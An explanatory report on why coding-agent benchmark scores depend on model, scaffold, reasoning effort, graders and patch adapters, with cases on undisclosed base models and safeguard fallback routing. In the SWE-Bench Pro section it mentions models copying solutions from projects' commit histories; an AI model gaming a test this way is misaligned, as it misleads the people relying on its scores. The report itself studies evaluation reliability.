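# Comparing benchmark scores of coding agents when models, tools and retrieval differ

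## How a coding agent gets its score

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it work on a code repository. The software sends the model a task, runs the commands the model generates, returns their output and controls when the run ends. Developers compare coding agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic check for each task. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the check.

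The model is only one part of what produces a coding agent's score, although announcements often attach the score to the model's name. The base model is the language model that the agent calls, identified by its exact version. The scaffold, which many sources call the harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, context management and stopping rules. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of these three parts a system and reports scores per system, because results depend on each part. The machine, the network and the grading code also affect the score, but they are part of the test, not the agent.

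### One task from issue to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that much of the field now uses. Its tasks come from GitHub, where users file issues (bug reports or feature requests) and programmers answer them with pull requests (proposed code changes). The researchers kept 2,294 of about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. Each of the 2,294 resolved an issue, changed the repository's test files and made at least one failing test pass.

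One of the tasks, django-11451, comes from the web framework Django. According to the issue, the login method `ModelBackend.authenticate()` should not query the database when the username is `None`. The maintainers' fix adds two lines that make the method return early if the username or password is missing. The task record holds the issue text, the identifier of the commit just before the fix, the fix (the reference patch) and the tests that came with it. The agent gets only the issue text and the code.

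Before the agent starts, the evaluator picks the task set and its version and decides what the agent may read. SWE-bench records include hints taken from developers' early comments on the pull request, but Jimenez and colleagues left these hints out of their own experiments. The evaluator then puts the repository in a container, an isolated environment with the right language version and libraries. The evaluator also chooses the container's processor and memory allowance, whether the repository's later history stays inside, and whether the container can reach the internet. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), lists 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a limit of 100 minutes per task for the agent.

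The scaffold starts a loop by sending the model its instructions and the issue. The model returns a tool call, perhaps a shell command that searches the code for `authenticate`. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In the Django task, the model might next open `backends.py`, edit the method, then write and run a small test. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or when the run hits a limit on time, steps, tokens or money.

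Most of the settings are part of this loop: model version, reasoning effort, sampling temperature, prompt wording, the set of tools, the treatment of long outputs, and every limit. Even a small change to one of them may affect scores. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the bash shell, used to read commands out of the model's text and now receives them as structured tool calls. The SWE-bench team warns that results from before and after that change are not necessarily comparable. The research group Epoch AI made a larger revision in February 2026, according to the changelog on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Because all three changed at once, nobody can attribute the gain to any one of them.

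When the loop stops, an adapter (the code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark) collects the agent's edits as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. The evaluator has to decide how to treat unfinished work. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Of the 642 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 78 reached the limit, and 65 of those passed. If they had counted every timeout as a failure, the score would have been about 10 percentage points lower.

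SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes a format for submitting patches for grading, with three fields for the task's identifier, a model name and the patch. The format has no field for the scaffold or the reasoning effort, so a reader learns these only if the evaluator reports them elsewhere.

The grader is the code that marks the agent's patch as a pass or a fail. In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, it resets the repository to the original commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the patch. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries once to repair its formatting. It then runs the tests and checks the results against two lists. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the maintainers' fix and must now pass; in the Django task, they check the behaviour the issue asks for. Pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix and must still pass. The median task has one fail-to-pass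 test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The patch passes only if every listed test passes, and a missing result counts as a failure.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lets the evaluator choose the time limit per task and the number of parallel workers, and recommends hardware without requiring it. Such details can determine a grade. Dan and colleagues found that on some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the test runner started up to 128 processes for a small test file and crashed before running any tests. The grade can also depend on whether grading happens in the agent's own container or a fresh one, because an agent can leave changes in its container that don't appear in its patch.

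The last step is to count the results. SWE-bench's grader sorts tasks into resolved, unresolved, empty patch and error. An error means the run produced no result because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run timed out. SWE-bench flags failures that probably stem from the infrastructure but keeps them in the total. An evaluator who reruns or drops those tasks will publish a different percentage for the same agent.

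### The benchmarks in late 2026

In the original SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues put the issue and some retrieved files into one prompt and asked the model for a patch straight away, with no agent loop. Claude 2, the best of the models they first tested, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The full set of 2,294 tasks is now used mainly as the source of smaller sets.

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, is the best known of these. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One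 task from the code checker Pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested for prior exposure could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means those tasks had been in the models' training data.

Scores kept climbing, and *SWE-bench Verified*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.0% as of September 2026. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, which it called extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A score of 97.0% means 15 failures, so unless the tests changed in between, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of those 82 tasks. Good guesses at unstated requirements and memory of the published fixes may each explain part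 of that, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the score alone.

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, was meant as the successor. Its public set has 731 longer tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check had flagged 200 tasks, and a parallel review by engineers had flagged 249. Some tasks could reject correct solutions because their tests were too strict or their prompts were misleading or left out requirements. Others had tests so thin that incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly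 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They also blocked network access except to the model and graded every patch in a fresh container. The best system, Claude Opus 5 at its "xhigh" effort setting in Claude Code, resolves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four, so the full set can hardly rank the leading systems. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, the tested systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two percentage points and the subset does not separate the top four either. The repairs do not stop models from recalling fixes they may have seen in training, since the public fixes are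 older than the models.

Terminal-Bench covers broader work at the command line, from software and security to science and hardware. Each task comes with its own container, a solution checked by humans and a set of tests. The tests check whatever the task asks for, such as a code patch, a database snapshot or a formal proof. The benchmark started with 80 tasks and has changed often since. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and 4.1 keeps the same tasks with updated checks. Under the Terminal-Bench team's current numbering, evaluators must run the agents again when the first digit changes, but need only regrade old runs when the second does.

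A Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, it reported that Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. For version 4.1, the release table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.8%, Gemini 4 Neon at 65.2% and a model labelled Kimi K3.1 at 59.7%. The two Kimi scores differ by 7.5 points, possibly because of the model variant, the updated checks, the scaffold or chance.

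### Three questions that a comparison may ask

People who compare two scores may want to know which model, scaffold or complete product is better. Each question needs a different experiment, but in every experiment both agents need the same tasks, grader, network rules, hardware, time limits and number of attempts.

To compare models, evaluators also have to use the same scaffold, down to the version. SWE-bench was open to any kind of system from the start, but its team later added a "bash only" leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, because the mixed leaderboard could not give an "apples-to-apples" comparison of models. CAIS does the same with another plain scaffold, Terminus-2. Reasoning effort is harder to equalise because developers use labels such as "high", "xhigh" and "max", and one company's "high" may not involve as much thinking as another's. A common scaffold may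 also suit some models better than others. CAIS found, for example, that GPT models did better in OpenAI's own Codex than in Terminus-2. Vals AI acknowledges that a given model may have a better scaffold but still prefers a uniform one. That choice is defensible, but the results then apply only to models in that scaffold.

A comparison of scaffolds keeps the base model and reasoning effort fixed and changes only the scaffold. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard allows something close to this, since it lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. But it has no column for reasoning effort, so readers have to assume that the effort was equal.

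Someone buying a tool can compare systems that differ in model, effort and scaffold, because the product includes all three. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent resolves 97.5% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in Codex resolves 96.9%. These are fair scores for the two systems under one protocol, but they do not show which model is better. Because the 95% intervals overlap widely, they do not firmly show which system is better either.

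### The score as a sum

A simple formula from the statistics of experiments makes the difference between the questions exact. For model m in scaffold s, at a fixed reasoning effort,

score(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s) + ε

The overall mean μ is the average score over all the models and scaffolds in the comparison. The model effect α(m) is model m's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect β(s) is scaffold s's average minus μ. The interaction γ(m, s) is how much better or worse a pair does than its two effects predict, for instance because a developer trained the model on that scaffold's tools. The noise ε is the part of the score that varies between runs.

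Subtracting the scores of two models run in the same scaffold cancels μ and β(s), leaving the difference in model effects, a difference in interactions and some noise. If the scaffolds differ, only μ cancels, so the difference in scaffold effects remains as well.

Dan and colleagues applied the same decomposition to single pass-or-fail outcomes for three open-weight models in three scaffolds, adding a term for the task. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was variation from run to run. Models and scaffolds can still matter to a benchmark score, because a single outcome depends mostly on the task and on luck, and much of that averages out over 642 tasks. The interaction was slightly larger than the scaffold effect, so a scaffold's advantage depended on the model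 inside it.

An invented example shows what this does to a published comparison. Suppose that one company reports 70% for model A in scaffold X, and another reports 60% for model B in scaffold Y. Nobody has run the other two combinations. Leave noise aside, and consider three ways in which the missing scores could turn out:

| | A in X (published) | A in Y | B in X | B in Y (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
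| Only the model matters | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the scaffold matters | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Both matter, and they interact | 70 | 50 | 64 | 60 |

The published scores are the same in every row. In the first row, model A is better by 10 points. In the second, the models are equal and the whole gap comes from the scaffold. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the two published scores alone, because the difference between the scores depends on more than one unknown.

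In the third row the overall mean is 61. Model A averages 60 and model B averages 62, so the model effects are −1 and +1. Scaffold X averages 67 and scaffold Y averages 55, so the scaffold effects are +6 and −6. The interaction is +4 for the two published pairs (A with X and B with Y) and −4 for the other two. A's published score is therefore 61 − 1 + 6 + 4 = 70, and B's is 61 + 1 − 6 + 4 = 60. A leads by 10 points because its scaffold's 12-point advantage outweighs the 2 points by which A is the weaker model on average.

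In this case, running both models in the same scaffold would not show which is better, because the ranking depends on which scaffold the evaluator chooses. Model A wins by 6 points in X, and model B wins by 10 in Y. Only the product question has the same answer in all three rows. In each, A in X beats B in Y by 10 points, whatever the cause.

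## Undisclosed and mismatched base models

Readers can make sense of a comparison between two models only if they know which models ran, and often they don't. A company may sell a coding agent without naming its base model, or train another company's model further and release it under a new name. An agent may call one model to search the code and another to edit it. A provider can also update a model without renaming it, not state the reasoning effort, or let a weaker model answer some requests.

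### Model names on the SWE-bench leaderboards

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) audits 254 submissions to four SWE-bench leaderboards. It uses the results and metadata that the SWE-bench team publishes for each submission, with no new runs.

Of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, only 61 (46%) carry a single usable model tag. The tags are also inconsistent. `claude-sonnet-4` and `claude-4-sonnet` refer to the same model, some names end with a date and others don't, and some entries give a web address instead of a model identifier. Liu and colleagues had to standardise the names by hand and work out each scaffold from the submission's title. They identified 30 models and 34 scaffolds, and found results for 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs.

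The other 73 submissions cannot be placed in a table of models by scaffolds. Some of them may come from agents that call several models, for which no single tag would be right. The audit's estimates of how much scaffolds matter therefore leave out more than half of the leaderboard and over-represent models that several teams built on. The 46% describes public submissions from 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence of how companies label their scores now.

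Even a usable tag may not identify the model version. Three submissions that combine the scaffold `epam-ai-run` with `claude-3-5-sonnet` resolved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffold changed between submissions. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, in June and October, and the standardised tag does not show which one each submission used, so part of the gain may have come from the model.

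### Composer 2 and other renamed models

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in agent, released its first Composer model in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted in his blog post *Composer* (2025) that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from an existing open one. When asked directly, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from rewards for its attempts. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reported that users had noticed Chinese text in Cursor's output. This is weak evidence of a Chinese base model, since most large models have learned some Chinese.

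Composer 2 followed in March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor reported scores of 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of issues in several programming languages. Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run" but did not name the base model.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn identified the undisclosed base model of Cursor's new coding model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier containing `kimi-k2p5-rl` in an outgoing request. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon confirmed the connection, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees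 instead.

In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Later that month, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it named Kimi K2.5 in the launch post.

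Windsurf, a rival editor now owned by Cognition, went through a similar change. When it launched its SWE-1.5 model in October 2025, it would describe the base only as a "leading open-source base model", as Willison noted in *Introducing SWE-1.5*. KrASIA reported that Windsurf then confirmed the Chinese company Z.ai as the supplier. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that the next version was trained from the same pre-trained model. In July 2026 Cognition (2026) announced SWE-1.7, built on Kimi K2.7.

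Vendors have said little about why they withheld the names. Rush's answer implies that the base matters less than the training added to it. After the discovery, Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, so the benchmark results differed from Kimi's. VentureBeat inferred two commercial motives, Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and some customers' wariness of Chinese suppliers. Cursor has not confirmed either motive, but Cognition's announcement of SWE-1.7 supports the second. Cognition wrote that "Concerns about Chinese base models are real" and reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns.

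### Dividing the credit for a score

The Composer case shows what readers can work out once they have the name. In March, the launch post gave them scores for Composer 2 but no score for the model underneath. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) added Kimi K2.5, both in Cursor's scaffold and as Moonshot had reported it:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold |
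|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |

The last two columns use the same scaffold, so the difference between them, apart from noise, comes from Cursor's further training. That difference is 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 25.3 on CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor draws from its own engineers' coding sessions. The gain over Moonshot's figures is smaller, at 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

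Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold than in Moonshot's own test, whereas Cursor trained Composer 2 with that scaffold's tools. Some of the 8.6 points may therefore reflect a better fit between model and scaffold (the interaction term γ in the formula above) rather than greater general coding ability. Running Composer 2 in a scaffold that neither company designed would help to separate the two, but Cursor tested its Composer models only in its own scaffold.

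These numbers partly support Rush's emphasis on further training, which made a large difference on two of the three benchmarks. But a training stage's share of the compute is a poor guide to how much it contributed to performance. The base model used about a quarter of the compute, yet in Cursor's scaffold it already scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 73.7 for Composer 2.

When a vendor does not disclose a product's base model, readers cannot subtract the base model's score from the product's. A high score could then come from a strong base model, the vendor's training or the scaffold. A ranking may also list two products as competing models when they share most of their training history. Naming the base models does not by itself make scores comparable. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) criticises an earlier study that ran the agent OpenHands on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and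 the agent Prometheus on DeepSeek-V3, so both the model and the scaffold differed.

An unnamed model also prevents anyone from repeating the run. Outsiders can download Kimi K2.5 and test it again in a year. If they know only a product name, they can send the same tasks to the vendor's servers, but they cannot tell whether the model has changed.

### Several models under one label

Some agents use more than one model by design. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found no common way of routing work among models. The sample excluded Cursor and Windsurf because their code is closed, but Cognition has described a Windsurf subagent, Fast Context, that uses separate models, SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini, to find relevant code. If the main model then fixes the bug, a score under its name includes the search model's work.

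Safeguards can also send some requests to a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens and has said it happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

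That average covers ordinary use, and the fallback rate on benchmarks can be very different. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general Intelligence Index. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and a chart in the article gives 100% for ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score under Fable 5's name would therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's work on every task.

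Claude Code switches to Opus 4.8 automatically and records the switch only as a separate event in the log. Through Anthropic's programming interface, Fable 5 refuses the request, and the evaluator must either retry it on Opus 4.8 or count a failure. Vals AI published scores under both rules. Its overall index barely changed (75.14% with fallback, 74.92% without), but Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% with fallback to 55.56% without. Neither rule isolates Fable 5's ability, because retrying measures the service that customers receive, including Opus 4.8's answers, and counting failures penalises refusals.

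The mixture can also change while the name stays the same. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor reported that the restored model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June score. The score fell only from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involve connecting software systems, but from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from logs and similar data.

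Mercor attributes the drop to the extra fallback. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, since Anthropic expected more false alarms in debugging, but Mercor doesn't report how many tasks Opus 4.8 handled. Whatever the cause, the name "Claude Fable 5" referred to two systems within a month, with scores about 10 points apart. Anthropic applies the same mechanism to two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on flagged cybersecurity requests, though less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

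Anthropic at first planned another safeguard that users would not have been able to see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's documentation for Fable 5, which described making the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, through methods such as changing the prompt and adjusting the model itself. The aim was to avoid speeding up developers who were likely to break Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and withdrew the policy after researchers protested. An evaluator could not have found such a change in the logs, because no other model would have handled the request.

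Labels can also credit a public model with a restricted model's results. Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's launch table showed the higher of the two models' scores, and that the scores on starred benchmarks, such as those for cybersecurity and biology, were Mythos 5's.

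### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort can change the same model's score. On CursorBench, GPT-5.5 scores 64.3% at its highest setting and 59.2% at its default, a difference of 5.1 points, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. For Claude Opus 4.7, the scores are 64.8% and 61.6%, a difference of 3.2 points.

Composer 2.5 scores 63.2% on the same benchmark. It comes third if its two rivals run at their highest effort and first if they run at their defaults. A table that omits the effort settings could accurately show either ranking. The size of the effort setting's effect is more informative than the ranking, because the margins are small and Cursor both wrote the benchmark and sells one of the three models.

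Published tables do not always state the effort level at which a model ran. In the technical report for Composer 2, Cursor marked Claude Opus 4.6 as "High" but gave no effort level for GPT-5.4, although it plotted low, medium and high versions of both models in a separate chart. Epoch AI also warns that some of the agent tools on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard set a fixed effort level themselves or adjust it during a run, in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct.

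### Whether a buyer needs the name

A vendor could rightly argue that customers making a narrow purchasing decision need only the score of the whole product, because that is what they are buying. Composer 2's score of 61.7% on Terminal-Bench was just as true before people knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and a buyer needs a fixed version number more than the name of the base model's supplier.

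A product's score applies only while the product stays as it was when tested. A team that chose Fable 5 in June for its debugging scores got a noticeably weaker service in July, although Mercor still ranked it first. A team that chose GPT-5.5 for its 64.3% on CursorBench but left the effort setting at its default would be using the system that scored 59.2%. A buyer who plans to put the model into a different scaffold cannot rely on the product's score at all, and Liu and colleagues advise such organisations to test the exact pair of model and scaffold they will deploy.

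Knowing the base model's name can also help buyers judge whether a product is worth its price. Someone who knew in March that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 could have tried the open model directly. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Some buyers also have legal or security rules about where their software comes from. Cognition evidently thought its customers would care how the base model handles human-rights requests, which a resolve rate does not measure.

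## Shell, editor and other tools

Two agents that call the same base model can score very differently because the model only generates text. The scaffold has to turn that text into commands and edits, and the adapter has to turn the edits into a patch that the grader accepts. A good tool can help a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail, and a fault in the scaffold or adapter can discard the model's correct work. Both change the resolve rate, so a difference in that rate doesn't show which one caused it.

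### What passes between the model and its tools

Each run starts with a system prompt, which holds general instructions, and a set of tool definitions. A definition gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments. A string-replacement editor, for example, takes the text to find and the text to replace it with.

The scaffold has to recognise a tool call in the model's reply before it can run it. Many scaffolds use the model provider's function-calling interface, which returns calls as structured data. Others search the reply for a command or XML-style tags. According to Rombaut, SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, has ten parsers so that the same tools work with models that format their calls differently.

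The scaffold sends the result back as text, and the wording of this text is a design choice. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024), a command that prints nothing produces the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". If the model's call is malformed, SWE-agent returns an error and prompts the model to try again.

The next model call contains the instructions, the earlier tool calls and some or all of their results. The original SWE-agent shortened each result to one line, except for the last five, while mini-SWE-agent keeps everything.

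Seven of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study use this loop as their main structure. Aider is an exception and gives the model no tools. The user picks the files, and Aider extracts the edits from the model's reply.

### One shell tool or many

In mini-SWE-agent, the model reads files with `cat`, searches with `grep` and edits with `sed` or a short script, all through the bash shell. According to the project's description, *Mini SWE Agent*, every command runs as a separate process, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next command. The developers chose this design because it works with almost any model and needs no extra software in the container.

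Other scaffolds, such as OpenCode and Pi, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Rombaut counted from 0 to 37 tools per scaffold, but every scaffold that lets the model choose its own actions supports reading, searching, editing and running code. A shell can do all four, so structured tools mostly change how easily the model can do them and what feedback it gets. For example, if a `sed` pattern matches nothing, the file stays the same and no warning appears, whereas a string-replacement tool can report that it did not find the text.

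Some scaffolds also change the tools to suit the model. Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one according to the model's abilities, and OpenCode chooses between string replacement and a patch format. Two models may therefore get different editing tools even when both run in OpenCode.

A browser lets the agent look at a rendered page, click on it and see what happens, which is hard to do from a shell. OpenHands was the only scaffold in Rombaut's sample with a built-in browser. A browser matters most when a fault is visible only on screen. *CUA-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of work, in which the agent writes code and operates the software within the same task, and automatic tests check the result. A browser helps less when the issue text fully describes the fault and unit tests check the fix, unless it gives the agent internet access, where the fix may already be public.

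### The SWE-agent experiment of 2024

Yang and colleagues, the team behind mini-SWE-agent, once argued for special tools and had data to support their case. They built an interface for language models and compared it with a plain Linux shell. The interface had search commands that returned at most 50 results, a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command that replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. A linter, which checks code for errors, rejected edits that introduced syntax errors.

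The SWE-agent paper compares SWE-agent's interface with a plain shell, using GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with a budget of $4 per task. SWE-agent resolved 18.0% of the tasks and the shell agent 7.3%, which gives the 10.7-point gain that the paper reports. But SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration and the shell agent's did not. The interface added 7.0 points when both prompts included a demonstration (18.0% against 11.0%) and 9.0 points when neither did (16.3% against 7.3%).

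Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Configuration | Resolve rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% | – |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
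| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |

The edit command mattered most. Editing was hard for GPT-4 Turbo even with the command. In a run on the full SWE-bench, 51.7% of attempts at a task included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed try.

A tool can also lower an agent's score. When the search interface showed matches one at a time, as many editors made for people do, the agent tended to page through all of them and use up its budget or context window. It scored higher with no search commands at all. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, since 2.3 points is only seven tasks out of 300 and could be chance.

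These gains were measured with GPT-4 Turbo and are a poor guide to current models. mini-swe-agent's developers say much of the special interface is now unnecessary because models have improved, and report that Gemini 3 Pro reaches 74% on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone. Adding structured tools also made little difference on SWE-Bench Pro V2 for two of the three open-weight models that Dan and colleagues tested.

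### Patches that do not apply

A grader can test a patch only if the patch applies. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), Zheng, Han and colleagues measured how much this step can lower scores. They ran the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, on 350 GitHub issues. The bare adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the task and left the model to write the patch as text. With the full adapter, the model edited the files through its tools, and the benchmark's software exported the changes with Git.

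The resolve rate, averaged over three runs for each adapter, was 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one. The share of patches that failed to apply was 69.1% with the bare adapter and less than 1.5% with the full one.

The model had to write a unified diff, the standard patch format. Each block of changes begins with a header such as `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@`, which means six lines starting at line 39 become eight. The changed lines follow, marked with plus and minus signs, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. A wrong count, an incorrect line of context or a missing line break at the end can make the patch fail, even if the fix itself is correct.

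Other experiments confirm that this format is difficult for models. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that diffs based on line numbers were far less accurate than rewriting the code in full, even when the input showed the line numbers. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) suggests that the format is difficult because models learn mostly from ordinary code, in which lines do not start with plus or minus signs. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that the best format depends on the size of the model and on the task. Requiring the same patch format from every model may therefore favour some of them.

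Patches that failed to apply explain most of the gap in Zheng and colleagues' test, but probably not all of it. Of the patches that did apply, about 62% passed with the bare adapter and about 72% with the full one. If every patch from the bare adapter had applied and 62% had passed, its score would have risen by about 43 points, compared with a total gap of 52. This estimate is rough because the patches that applied may have come from easier tasks. Some of the remaining gap may be a real benefit of the full adapter, which lets the model edit the files, run the changed code and correct it.

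Many scaffolds now use string replacement instead of diffs, which removes the need for line numbers. String replacement also fails more safely than the line-range edits of the original SWE-agent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested what happens when a file changes after the agent has read it. Exact string replacement and unified diffs either worked or failed with an error, while line-range edits could overwrite the wrong lines without warning.

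The grader can cause the same kind of loss. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, it applied the hidden tests as a patch to the agent's files. Some correct solutions had to update a sample configuration file that the patch also changed, so the patch no longer applied. Dan and colleagues found that 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 combined failed for this reason. The failures stopped after they changed the grader to restore such files before applying the patch.

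### Missing output and unreadable tool calls

A scaffold may also fail to get usable work out of a model. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) asked agents to write or update tests for Java projects after a code change. They ran two models, each in its developer's native scaffold and in SWE-agent, with the same task prompt. They recorded a harness failure when the agent produced no test or a malformed edit that could not be applied.

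| Base model and scaffold | Writing tests: success | Writing tests: harness failures | Updating tests: success | Updating tests: harness failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in SWE-agent | 66.1% | 14.1% | 65.6% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 77.5% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in SWE-agent | 68.6% | 10.1% | 73.9% | 3.5% |

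These failures account for nearly all of SWE-agent's disadvantage in writing tests. Excluding them, Opus 4.7 succeeds about 77% of the time in SWE-agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 76%, close to the 77.5% that both reach in their native scaffolds.

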